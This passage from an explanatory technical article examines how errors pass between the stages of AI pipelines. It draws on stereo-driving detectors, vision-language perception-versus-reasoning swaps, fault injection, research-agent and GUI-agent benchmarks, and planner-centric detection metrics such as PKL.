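The avoidable error L₃ − L₀ is then the sum of the upstream error (L₁ − L₀), the downstream approximation error (L₂ − L₁) and the downstream estimation error (L₃ − L₂). Upgrading the upstream model can increase any of these three errors.

Upstream error rises if the new model discards information the downstream task needs. For instance, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs almost identically, which would make a downstream model that identifies breeds much less accurate. Approximation error rises if the new output is closer to the truth but is in a form the downstream model can't use. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that can only separate points by a straight line. The upgrade moves the points closer to their true positions, where no straight line separates the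 two classes well. Estimation error rises if the downstream model could use the new output in principle but has too few training examples to learn how.

If two upstream models feed the same downstream model, part of the upstream error is a compatibility error, the loss that would disappear if one upstream model were replaced by the ideal partner for the other. Suppose 80% of the warehouse's labels are printed and 20% handwritten. One reader gets every printed label right and every handwritten one wrong, so it scores 80%. A second reader gets every handwritten label right but only half of the printed ones, so it scores 60%. If the shelf chooser can tell print from handwriting, it can use the correct reader for every parcel. If an engineer replaces the second reader with a copy of the first, that reader's score rises from 60% to 80%, but the pair now misreads every handwritten label, and retraining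 the shelf chooser cannot recover the lost addresses.

Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic driving system. Its first model compares images from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, the shift in an object's position between them. Nearer objects shift more. The system converts disparity into a three-dimensional point cloud, and separate models use the cloud and the images to detect cars and pedestrians.

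The researchers trained two versions of the disparity model, an old one that minimised errors in depth and a new one that minimised errors in disparity. The new version reduced the average error on the disparity test from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors for each version and tested them on KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings. With the new version, one type of detector's score for cars fell from 39.91 to 38.75 (average precision, where higher is better), and a second type also did worse on cars.

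The likely reason is that depth is inversely proportional to disparity. If a camera pair's depth in metres is 400 divided by disparity in pixels, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and underestimating it by one pixel puts the object about a quarter of a metre too far away. An object at 50 metres has a disparity of 8 pixels, so the same error puts it 7 metres too far away. The old version was trained to avoid depth errors and was therefore more accurate for distant objects. Its disparity error was about 1.1 beyond 20 metres and 1.32 within 20 metres, whereas the new version's was about 1.2 at every distance. The new version did better on the overall disparity test because it was more accurate at close range, but most of the cars were further away.

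This case could be seen as a poor choice of component score. If the engineers had judged the disparity model by its depth errors, they might not have counted the new version as an upgrade. Car detection also dropped by only about one point, and Wu and colleagues give no margin of error for the drop.

The pedestrian results are harder to explain that way. The pedestrian test only included people within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was better, yet the score of the first type of detector fell from 34.42 to 27.64. Wu and colleagues suspected that distant pedestrians in the training data were the cause, because their point clouds had become noisier and made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. After the researchers removed pedestrians beyond 20 metres from the training data, the detector scored higher with the new disparity model (34.20) than with the old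 one (30.53).

Even then, the first detector scored 34.20 with the new disparity model and the reduced training data, slightly below its original 34.42. The second type rose from 43.02 to 46.14 after both changes. An engineer who tested the upgrade with only one of these detectors could have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Swapping perception and reasoning between models

A single vision-language model has no separate detector that an engineer could replace. Researchers can still create a boundary by having one model describe an image in words and another use the description to answer a question. (Evaluators make similar swaps between planners and grounding models in screen-operating agents.)

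Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, used this method on puzzles in the style of ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule, which the solver has to apply to a new case. AI models have done poorly on many of these puzzles that people find easy, and researchers often took this as evidence that models reason badly. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were failing to recognise the objects in the pictures.

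One test used ACRE, a set of puzzles about a board that lights up when certain objects are on it. After six examples, the solver has to say whether each new combination of objects would light the board or leave it dark, or that the examples don't determine which. The weak model was LLaVA-1.5 and the strong one was GPT-4o. The describing model received one image at a time, so it could not describe a pattern across several images.

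The weak model alone scored 22.0%. It scored 34.5% when its own descriptions were added to the images, and 82.5% with the strong model's descriptions. The strong model alone scored 93.0%. Adding the strong model's descriptions closed about 85% of the gap between the two models, which is strong evidence that the weak model could do most of the necessary reasoning once it had good descriptions of the images.

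But Wang and colleagues didn't test the opposite combination, in which the strong model reasons from the weak model's descriptions. If that had scored 45%, perception would clearly be the main difference between the models. If it had scored 80%, improving either ability would have been enough to solve most of the puzzles, and the gap would seem to come from perception only because the researchers tried that swap first. The test would also require hiding the images from the strong model, since it could otherwise use them instead of the descriptions. In the actual experiment, the reasoning model always received both.

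Writing the descriptions may also have involved some of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues told the describing model to attend to features that people naturally notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. They argue that any gain from a model's own descriptions must come from better perception, because the puzzles' rules stay equally hard to infer. However, choosing which features to mention reduces the number of rules a solver has to consider. Text may also be easier for these models to reason about than images, even if they perceive both correctly.

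The researchers checked their conclusion by reading the models' written reasoning and assigning each failure to the earliest step that went wrong. When the models worked from images alone, perception errors accounted for 84% to 89% of failures on each of the three puzzle sets. In a sample of 50 ACRE puzzles, the weak model working by itself made 32 perception errors and 6 reasoning errors. When it was given the strong model's descriptions, it made no perception errors and 9 reasoning errors.

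The labelling rule explains the rise from 6 to 9. If a model misperceives a picture and would also have misunderstood the puzzle's rule, the failure is labelled only as a perception error, so the reasoning error is not counted until the perception is fixed. The effect was larger on Bongard-LOGO, a set of puzzles about line drawings. In a sample of 100 puzzles, GPT-4o's own descriptions cut perception errors from 32 to 13 and raised reasoning errors from 6 to 14. The share of failures that begin with perception can therefore be much larger than the share that better perception would fix.

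### Repeats with newer models

GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 are now several generations old. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used newer models and ran swaps in both directions, including the one missing from the ACRE experiment, on 17 benchmarks. They tested four open-weight models (two small Qwen models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 27B), with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna as the stronger partners.

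For each question a model had got wrong, a stronger model described the image without seeing the question, and the original model tried again with that description. In the reverse test, the original model wrote the description and the stronger model answered from it. On average, better descriptions recovered 43% to 48% of each model's failures, and better reasoning recovered 33% to 43%. Improving perception still helped more than improving reasoning, but the gap was much smaller than on ACRE.

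The balance also varied between tasks, and a benchmark's name seems to be a poor guide to what a given model lacks. On MathVista, which is meant to test mathematical reasoning about figures, better descriptions recovered two to three times as many failures as better reasoning in all four models. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, better reasoning recovered more. On MME, a broad test of visual abilities, better reasoning helped the smallest model more, while better descriptions helped Gemma 3 more.

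On MME, better descriptions fixed 55% of the smallest model's failures and better reasoning fixed 70%, but together the two sets covered only about 74%. Either change alone must therefore have fixed about half of the failures. Calling one of these a perception error or a reasoning error is arbitrary, because the weaker reasoner could succeed if given a better description, and a stronger reasoner could succeed without one.

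The scoring rule favoured perception. A failure counted as recovered by better perception if the model succeeded in any of four attempts, one with and one without the original image for each of two describing partners. The reverse test allowed only two attempts, and a success counted only if the stronger partner could also solve the question from the image. Random guessing among four options would produce at least one right answer 68% of the time in four attempts, compared with 44% in two. The models weren't simply guessing, but the small average advantage for perception may be due to this difference in scoring. Each benchmark also contributed only 200 questions, so the percentages for the easier benchmarks depend on few failures.

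Yang and colleagues supported the method by showing that its results predict how much reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, helps on a benchmark. It tended to help less where better descriptions recovered many failures, and more where better reasoning covered a larger share of the recoverable failures. This would make sense if the training mostly improved reasoning.

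Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, tested whether models could learn a new visual concept from one positive example and a few negative ones. If the positive example is a striped, furry, cat-shaped figure, the negative examples might rule out the stripes and the fur, leaving the shape as the definition. Several of the 16 open-weight models struggled even when given the correct list of attributes, so better perception would not have been enough. Others did much worse with attributes they had identified themselves than with the correct ones.

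Ogata and colleagues also found that models do substantially better when told which kinds of attribute to consider. This was true even of GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 4 Argon, two of the strongest models in the study. It supports the suspicion that Wang and colleagues' instructions to attend to objects, colours and shapes did more than improve the models' perception.

For the strongest models, the evidence about perception and reasoning is less direct. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) gave three older models verified descriptions of puzzles, and all three improved. The gain on sequence-completion puzzles was nearly 42 percentage points for a small LLaVA model but only about 3 for GPT-4o, which already described most puzzles correctly. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were not part of that experiment; they described 209 puzzles and solved them in the same response, and a judge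 model checked the descriptions.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well after an incorrect description as after a correct one. They gave wrong answers to 9% and 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly, and the published rates imply that they solved about 27 of the 30 and 28 of the 32 puzzles they had described incorrectly. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, solved 69% of puzzles after a correct description but only about 23% after an incorrect one. The mistakes in the newer models' descriptions were apparently either irrelevant to the puzzle or absent from whatever the models used to solve it, so correcting those descriptions might have had little effect.

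*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a very large effect on ARC-AGI-3, in which a player has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by acting. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a level after 200 to 300 actions when given it as a grid of 4,096 numbers, but solved the same level in 12 to 24 actions when given it as a picture. This was a single trial on a single level, and it changed the format of the input rather than the model's ability to perceive.

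Banwait also tried a harder level with and without a briefing. The model succeeded only with the briefing, and Banwait concluded that its planning had been sound all along. But the briefing explained what the objects did and how the game worked, which a player normally has to infer, so it supplied part of the reasoning as well as the perception.

### Damaging a component on purpose

Engineers have long tested computers by deliberately introducing faults, a method called fault injection. In a pipeline, they can alter what one component passes to the next and measure how much worse the final output gets.

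In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) simulated a car that had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five other vehicles with right of way approached. The researchers left the sensors and perception software unchanged but altered the list of vehicles that perception passed to the control software. These changes, which they call hallucinations, could delete a vehicle, invent one, hide a whole region, shift positions in two different ways or delay the information by a fraction of a second.

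The study compared 8,695 simulations without injected faults to 9,661 with them. The odds of a collision were 3.09 times as high with the faults, though collisions remained rare, and the average distance to the nearest vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. Missing a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, a blind region by 4.9, detecting a vehicle that was not there by 2.2, and a delay by 1.8. Errors in the estimated distance of vehicles from the intersection reduced the safety margin but did not clearly increase collisions.

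At this intersection, a detector that mostly missed vehicles would therefore be more dangerous than an equally accurate one that mostly reported vehicles that weren't there. To estimate the danger, an engineer would also need to know how often a real detector makes each kind of mistake. Fault injection can't measure this, because the researchers chose the fault rates themselves, from 1% to 50%.

The overall figure of 3.09 reflects that choice. In half of the conditions, the software determined once, at the start of each run, whether to introduce a lasting fault. At the chosen rates, about four fifths of those runs would have had no fault. The odds would presumably have been higher if every run had contained one. The control software was also deliberately simple. It looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach it. A controller that slowed the car when vehicles appeared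 and disappeared might handle missed detections better or false detections worse.

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, used the same method on a language-model pipeline that made a decision about a consumer complaint, audited the decision and escalated difficult cases. Rahman shortened the evidence, removed parts of it or added conflicting information. In all nine comparisons, fewer outputs met the criterion for success than with intact evidence. But the share of outputs in the correct format, which is often checked automatically in such components, rose slightly in all nine, though three of those rises could be chance. An engineer who monitored only the format would have thought the pipeline was doing better.

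The audit stage detected the damage in every correctly formatted output, but the escalation stage never recovered from it. The lack of recovery may be less serious than it sounds, because the criterion for success included the model's own verdict on whether the result was valid, and a model may be right to reject a decision when half of the evidence is missing. The experiment covered only 60 cases and one model, GLM-5.2.

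### Limits of the design

An oracle is better than any component engineers could build, so its result can be a poor forecast of a real upgrade. In the stereo experiment, Wu and colleagues also tried perfect disparity values, which raised the first car detector's score from 39.91 to 68.06. However, the better disparity model that was actually available lowered the score by a point, so an engineer who prioritised disparity because of the oracle's 28-point gain could have made the detector worse. The oracle result shows that large gains are possible from improving disparity, but not that every improvement will help.

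Real upgrades may also fix errors that don't affect the system's result. A new label reader that fixes half of all misread labels may not deliver half of the oracle's benefit. It would deliver none if it fixed only house numbers on streets where every house shares a shelf. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing imperfect repairs by using only some of the workers' corrections. This would give a more realistic forecast if those corrections resembled the ones a better component would make. A random half probably wouldn't, since an upgrade is likely to fix the easy cases first.

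The result also depends on the state of the other components, and it no longer holds once they change. A perfect shelf chooser would raise the robot's success rate by about 9 percentage points today. If the robot learned to notice and repair 80% of its failed rounds, the same chooser would add less than 2, because most of the parcels lost to the current chooser's errors would already reach the right shelf. A team that ranks its components once and works through the list for a year may therefore spend the second half of that year on the wrong ones.

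Finally, the design needs a place where someone can insert a different output. Nushi and colleagues require outputs that people can read and correct, which excludes the lists of numbers that many driving models pass between their parts. Their method also covers only systems without loops. In a loop, the oracle would have to supply a correct output at every step, including in situations that arise only because of its earlier corrections. A simulator can supply these outputs because it stores every vehicle's position. With a robot in a real warehouse, a person would have to correct outputs as fast as the robot produces them, or engineers would have to settle for the narrower test of changing one step in one recorded run.

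## Benchmarks that test each stage separately

Repairing a component and rerunning the system takes a lot of work for every system tested. A stage benchmark is simpler because it gives one stage correct inputs and scores the output against a reference answer, without running the later stages. If the benchmark also includes a full run, in which the stage receives the earlier stages' actual outputs, the difference between the stage's two scores estimates its carried-over error.

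For instance, the warehouse robot's shelf chooser might pick the right shelf for 900 of 1,000 parcels when given correct, typed-in addresses, but for only 860 when given the label reader's addresses. The chooser's own mistakes would then account for 100 wrong shelves, and misread labels for about 40 more. This estimate is valid only if nothing but the addresses differed between the two tests. If several stages come before the one under test, the difference in scores combines their errors, and the engineer would have to correct the errors one stage at a time to tell them apart.

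### Research projects in seven stages

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) made this comparison for AI systems that carry out whole research projects. A project has seven stages: literature review, research claims, method design, experiment planning, experimental execution, results analysis and paper writing. The main task came from a published paper on predicting movements from brain recordings when the recorded neurons change between sessions. The systems received a research brief and the data but not the paper. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored the systems' work on 99 items based on that paper, including how well the work established ten specific claims.

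In an end-to-end run, a system went through all seven stages, building on its own earlier work. In a stagewise run, it did each stage in a fresh workspace, starting from rewritten versions of the paper's outputs from earlier stages.

Nine systems completed two end-to-end runs each. On average, they scored 60.9 out of 100 for design and planning (the first four stages), 42.2 for experimental execution and 45.7 for analysis and writing. Execution is the fifth stage, so its score also reflects errors from the first four, and the lower score doesn't establish that the systems are worse at carrying out experiments than at planning them. AutoResearchClaw, for example, failed once because of a missing software import and once because it misidentified the dataset. It scored zero for results analysis both times because it had no results to analyse, so those scores don't show how well it can do that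 stage.

Three of the systems also did stagewise runs. The table shows averages over two runs and both judges.

| System | Overall score, end to end | Overall score, stagewise | Gain overall | Gain in execution | Gain in literature review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 57.2 | 73.9 | 16.7 | 31.4 | 3.1 |
| Kimi Code with K3 | 59.5 | 71.7 | 12.2 | 18.9 | −3.7 |

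In the stagewise runs, where each stage received correct inputs, two of the three systems no longer did worse at execution than at design and planning. Claude Code scored about 84 for execution and 73 for design and planning, and Kimi Code scored about 77 and 73. Codex still did worse at execution, with 60 compared to 77 for design and planning. An engineer who saw only the end-to-end scores might have tried to improve Claude Code's ability to run experiments, when its plans seem to have been the larger problem.

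However, the gains reflect more than carried-over error. Literature review is the first stage and starts from the same brief in both kinds of run, so earlier errors can't affect it. Yet Codex scored 13 points higher on it in the stagewise runs. Some of that may be chance, but Codex also worked longer when the project was split up. Its first end-to-end run ended after 18 minutes, while the seven separate stages took 73 minutes in total. Extra time can't explain Claude Code's gain, because its first stagewise run was shorter than its first end-to-end run.

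From the third stage on, the correct inputs also included the paper's ten claims and the criteria for establishing them, which the systems lacked in an end-to-end run. In that run, a system wrote its own claims, but the judges still graded it on the paper's. For example, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol tested how well its method worked with 70% of the recorded neurons, while the paper's criterion required a test with 20%. It reported success on eight claims, and Opus 5 accepted three. Some of these shortfalls may come from reasonable research plans that differed from the paper's. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may undervalue valid alternatives.

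Even a perfect analysis of a failed experiment's results can earn at most three of the four points for results analysis. In the stagewise runs, the systems analysed the paper's results, which mostly supported its claims. A system's analysis score could therefore rise even if it analysed both sets of results equally well.

Stagewise runs scored higher for all three systems, in both pairs of runs and under both judges, but the size of the gain depended on the judge. For Claude Code's second pair of runs, the gain was 5.0 points under Opus 5 and 29.2 under GPT-6 Astra. A difference in overall strictness would largely cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other, but the judges' scores also differed on particular pieces of work. One of Claude Code's stagewise analyses received 77.5 from Opus 5 and 7.5 from GPT-6 Astra.

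Opus 5's scoring was also inconsistent. It gave one end-to-end run full marks for completing all ten claims but recorded only three criteria as met. The scoring rules allow full completion marks for a claim only when its criterion is met. Despite these problems, the two judges ranked the nine systems almost identically, so their scores are more trustworthy for comparing systems than for measuring how many points a system loses to carried-over error.

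A second task, based on a paper on time-series forecasting, used one judge and one reported run per system and gave similar results. Correct inputs raised overall scores by 9.0, 33.5 and 33.4 points. But Codex, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol, established all eleven required claims in its end-to-end run and only nine in its stagewise run. Chance differences between runs can evidently outweigh the benefit of correct inputs.

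### Grounding and task success on screens

Screen-operating agents, unlike research projects, have an obvious perception stage. In *MMBench-GUI*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe such an agent's work as perceiving accurately, reasoning properly and acting precisely. Their benchmark has four levels. The first asks multiple-choice questions about screenshots, and the second tests grounding by asking for the position of a button or other element. The third has 719 tasks within a single application, and the fourth has 248 tasks across several applications.

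The table compares agents on the first three levels, with up to 50 steps allowed per task. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Understanding | Grounding | Single-application tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 37.7 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 2.9 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 66.3 | 41.8 | 13.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | not reported | 64.3 | 23.0 |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 39.2 | 74.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | not reported | not reported | 26.6 |

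Grounding scores predicted task success quite well, but understanding scores did not. UI-TARS-72B-DPO, which its developers trained to operate screens, did poorly on the questions about screenshots but completed more tasks than any other single model. The comparison includes few models, and the two UI-TARS models had probably learned other things about carrying out tasks besides where to click.

Wang and colleagues tried to isolate grounding by combining models. GPT-4o completed 9.35% of the single-application tasks when it both planned and located the elements, and 26.60%, about 2.8 times as many, when UI-TARS-1.5-7B located the elements for it. UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone completed 23.02%, so adding GPT-4o as the planner multiplied its success rate by only about 1.15. The researchers concluded that grounding was the main bottleneck.

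Each of those multipliers comes from a single pair of agents. GPT-4o alone completed about 67 tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B about 166 and the combination about 191. The difference of roughly 25 tasks between UI-TARS-1.5-7B and the combination could be due to chance, but the difference of 124 between GPT-4o alone and the combination could not.

This study varied both grounding and planning, whereas the ARC-style puzzle experiment varied only perception, but it changed the two abilities by very different amounts. Grounding improved from 2.9% to 64.3%, roughly the difference between an agent that almost never clicks in the right place and one that usually does. For planning, the researchers replaced a small model trained for screen tasks with GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model, and did not measure how much better it plans. The results show that an agent with almost no grounding ability benefits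 enormously from gaining some, but not that another ten points of grounding would help more than an equally large improvement in planning.

Grounding has since improved considerably. *BiGrounder* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.5% on the same grounding test for a model with only 4 billion parameters, compared with 74.3% for the best model in the 2025 study. Shi, Fu and colleagues also paired several grounding models with GPT-4o as the planner. Their own model had the highest success rate on both sets of tasks, one of which was OSWorld, a widely used desktop benchmark, but they call the gains "modest". Modest gains are what one would expect if grounding were no longer the main bottleneck for agents with that planner.

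It may still be one in professional software, where screens are dense and the targets small. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a grounding test on high-resolution screenshots of such software, the new model hit 66.6% of the targets. StepFun's *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) gives both kinds of score for one model with 8 billion parameters: 62.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro and, counting the best of three attempts, 48.5% on OSWorld. We can't tell from these two figures how many OSWorld failures were due to missed clicks, because the tests use different screens and an agent that misses can often try again.

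Giving an agent the correct click positions and rerunning the tasks would answer the question more directly. Neither study did this with the leading models of late 2026, which are much stronger than GPT-4o. A better planner might recover from missed clicks, making grounding less important. It might also solve the planning problems that now end many runs, in which case missed clicks would cause a larger share of the remaining failures. On ordinary screens, grounding is probably no longer the main limit, as it was in mid-2025, but the evidence for the strongest agents is indirect.

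### From objects to decisions

Two other benchmarks test models at successive levels, from perception to decisions. *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models with 6,650 questions about 1,295 driving photographs. At the object level, a model picks the object that matters most for the driver's decision and identifies the state of a given object, such as a traffic light. At the scene level, it identifies the weather and any special conditions, such as roadworks. At the decision level, it chooses the best action and judges how risky another action would be.

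Models that did better on objects tended to do better on decisions, with a correlation of about 0.70 between the two average scores across the eleven models in the main results. That correlation is not strong enough for object scores to replace a test of decisions. Phi, a model with 6 billion parameters, scored about 62% on objects and 38% on decisions, while a Llama model with 90 billion scored 57% and 47%. Larger models also tend to do better on both, so the correlation is not evidence that better perception causes better decisions.

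Tang and colleagues examined whether each model's scores on the different tasks were correlated. For the two Qwen models whose results they discuss, most correlations between tasks were between −0.2 and 0.2. They conclude that good perception does not reliably lead to good decisions.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the benchmark asks each question separately and a model never receives its own earlier answer. A model can also choose the right action after misjudging the scene. For example, a model that considers a pedestrian more important than a red light will still stop. Correct guesses also make scores on individual multiple-choice questions noisy, which weakens correlations.

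A smaller test in the same study offers better evidence that some models overlook details that should affect their decisions. Tang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of very similar photographs and asked models for the best action in each photograph. A Llava model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly for about 45% of individual photographs. If its errors were independent, it would have got both photographs right in about 20% of pairs, but it did not do so for any pair. One would expect this result from a model that gives the same answer to both photographs when a small difference between them calls for different actions.

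*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the abilities a robot needs for household tasks. It divides these into 14 skills, including pointing at an object, judging its direction, planning a path and predicting the next action. It also includes 35 longer episodes, such as putting an apple in the sink, each divided into a chain of questions that draw on those skills. A model passes an episode only if it answers every question correctly.

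Skill scores predicted success on whole episodes poorly. InternVL3-8B averaged 38.4 across the 14 skills and passed 3 of the 35 episodes, while the larger InternVL3-14B averaged 34.3 and passed 10. Across the ten open-weight models in the main results, the correlation between average skill score and episode score is only about 0.15, though with so few episodes, chance could hide a stronger relationship. The average also weights all 14 skills equally, however often an episode uses them. Grounding may have been a better predictor on screens because most steps there require it and the models' scores ranged from 3% to 74%.

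Better low-level skills can still be useful even when the correlation is weak. Qi and colleagues gave models extra tools for detecting objects, estimating depth and tracking where things are. With these tools, average performance on simulated pick-and-place tasks rose by 20.17%, and a real robot arm picked up the requested object more often. However, those tasks depend heavily on choosing the right grasp point, and the tools also included a record of events and of relations between objects, so they provided more than better perception.

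### What separate tests leave out

Tests of a single stage usually give it cleaner inputs than it gets in use. StepFun tested its 8-billion-parameter model on 3,146 single actions in everyday phone apps and on 235 complete tasks. The model got 89.91% of the single actions right but completed only 52.50% of the tasks. Independent errors alone could produce a gap of this size, since a model with that accuracy would get six actions in a row right about 53% of the time. But one wrong tap can also open a screen that a test of single, prepared actions would not include.

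A grounding model's accuracy also depends on how the instruction is worded. In MMBench-GUI, UI-TARS-72B-DPO found 78.6% of elements on Windows screens from descriptions of their appearance and position, but only 51.8% from descriptions of their function. In a complete agent, the planner chooses the wording, so the same grounding model could perform very differently with two planners. Shi and colleagues tested this sensitivity by describing each of 564 elements in four equivalent ways. Their model found 14.8% of the elements with some wordings but not others.

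An engineer can make a stage test more realistic by using a sample of the previous stage's actual outputs as inputs, including mistakes, and scoring the result against the correct final answer. The shelf chooser's test could use misread addresses and give credit for asking for a second photograph when an address doesn't exist. The test would need updating whenever the label reader changed, because a new reader would make different mistakes. Clean inputs are still useful for testing what the shelf chooser can do when the earlier stages make no mistakes.

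Testing each stage separately can also miss failures in the connection between stages. GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 26.6% of single-application tasks but only 8.8% of tasks involving several applications. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to poor memory for information from other applications and to a limited set of available actions. Several agents had no command for switching browser tabs, so the researchers could not test them on web tasks that required switching. Such an agent might understand two pages and locate every button on them but be unable to move between them. Neither the multiple-choice questions nor the grounding test would reveal this, because neither requires the agent to carry information between applications or issue the missing command.

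Separate tests are harder to interpret when one model performs every stage. The stages share a memory that grows during a run, but a stage test typically starts with that memory empty. They also share the model's parameters, so training that improves grounding can change how the model plans, and earlier planning scores may no longer apply. Engineers would have to repeat all the stage tests and a full run after each round of training.

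Testing the stages together can produce different results from testing them separately. If an evaluator asks a driving model about the key object and the best action in separate sessions, the evaluator can't tell from the answers whether the decision depended on the object. Asking both questions in one session lets the model use its first answer in the second. But naming the object first may itself improve the decision, and a car that skips that step on the road would not get the benefit.

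## Driving studies that compare component scores with driving results

An engineer who picks the detector or planner with the best benchmark score assumes it will also make the car drive best. Researchers can test that assumption by collecting a component score and a driving score for each of several systems and calculating how closely the two are related. In the warehouse, an engineer could install ten label readers in the same robot, one at a time, and compare each reader's accuracy on the 1,000 stored photographs with the number of parcels the robot delivers to the right shelf in a day. If the robot delivered more parcels correctly with the more accurate readers, the engineer could choose the next reader by testing candidates on the photographs instead of running days of deliveries.

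These studies usually summarize the comparison with a correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the two scores rise together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one falls perfectly as the other rises. The Pearson coefficient measures how closely the results follow a straight line, while the Spearman coefficient compares only the rankings. Some component scores count errors, and a good score of this kind should have a strongly negative correlation with driving results.

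A correlation doesn't prove that the component caused the difference in results. If the ten readers came in ten different robots, the makers of the best readers might also have built the best arms. Studies of detection and prediction usually avoid this problem by changing one component in an otherwise identical simulated car. Comparisons of planners often rely on published results for whole driving systems, which differ in many ways.

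### Measures of detection, prediction and planning

A detector places a three-dimensional box around each object it finds, and the standard measure of its accuracy is average precision. For example, a scene contains four cars and a detector reports four boxes. Ranked from highest to lowest confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, counting from the top of the ranking. It is 100% when the detector finds the first and second cars and 75% when it finds the third. The detector never finds the fourth car, which counts as zero, so its average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of these scores over classes such as cars, trucks and pedestrians.

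The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), named after a widely used set of driving recordings, also measures how good the correct boxes are. Half of the score is mAP, and the other half is the average of five quality scores, for position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. A detector with an mAP of 0.6 and an average quality of 0.7 would have an NDS of 0.65.

Evaluators score motion prediction by measuring how far a forecast is from the path a road user actually took. If a forecast for a cyclist is wrong by 1, 2 and 3 metres after one, two and three seconds, the average displacement error is 2 metres and the final displacement error is 3 metres. Some predictors output several possible paths, and evaluators may count only the one closest to the actual path.

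In open-loop tests of planners, evaluators often measure the displacement between the planned path and the path a human driver took. A planner that passes a parked van where the human waited behind it gets a large error, even if passing was safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* warns that displacement errors often don't measure route progress, collision avoidance, compliance with traffic rules, comfort and recovery from the planner's own mistakes.

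*WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, still uses mAP and NDS for detectors, and displacement error and a collision rate for planners. The collision rate is the percentage of recorded frames in which the planned path crosses an annotated obstacle. A frame counts even if the planner would have corrected the path a moment later.

### Scoring a detector by its effect on the plan

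In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) objected that standard detection measures penalise missing a distant parked car as much as missing a car braking just ahead. They proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change a planner's output.

They first trained a neural network to imitate human drivers. Given a map and the objects detected over the previous two seconds, it assigns a probability to each place the car might be at a series of moments over roughly the next four seconds. The network runs twice on each scene, once with the true objects and once with the detector's. The score, called planning KL-divergence or PKL, adds up the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

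PKL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability of position x given the true objects, Q(x) is its probability given the detected objects, and the sum covers all positions and moments. A perfect detector scores zero.

For example, suppose there are only two possible positions at one moment, further along the road or stopped. With the true objects, the planner gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector reports a non-existent truck directly ahead, these might become 10% and 90%, which gives a PKL of 1.76. If it reports a non-existent car parked off the road, they might become 88% and 12%, which gives a PKL of only 0.002, although average precision would treat the two false boxes alike.

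However, PKL measures how much a plan changes, not how much harm the change would do. If the detector misses an obstacle that the car should stop for, the planner's probability of stopping might fall from 90% to 10%. The PKL would again be 1.76, even though this error could cause a crash and the phantom truck could cause only a needless stop.

Philion and colleagues tested their measure, PKL, by asking people which of two sets of detection errors in the same scene was more dangerous. They chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed, and 79% of the 730 responses agreed with PKL. This supports the idea that PKL captures something NDS misses. But the participants watched two-second animations, some of their comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task, and nobody measured how a car would have driven with either set of errors.

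### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) measured how the same simulated car drove with 16 different object detectors. They trained eight types of detector that use lidar (laser range measurements) and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. The planner, PlanT, and the rest of the software stayed the same. With each detector, the car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic in CARLA, a driving simulator.

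The driving score was based on how much of each route the car completed, with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. For the planner-centric measures, the researchers calculated the average and final displacement between the paths PlanT planned from the true objects and those it planned from the detected ones. The table shows the absolute value of each measure's correlation with the driving score.

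| Measure of the detector | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

All five measures predicted driving results well, and the ordinary detection scores predicted them at least as well as the planner-centric ones. Calculating the detection measures takes about four minutes, while testing one detector on all the routes takes three days on a single graphics card.

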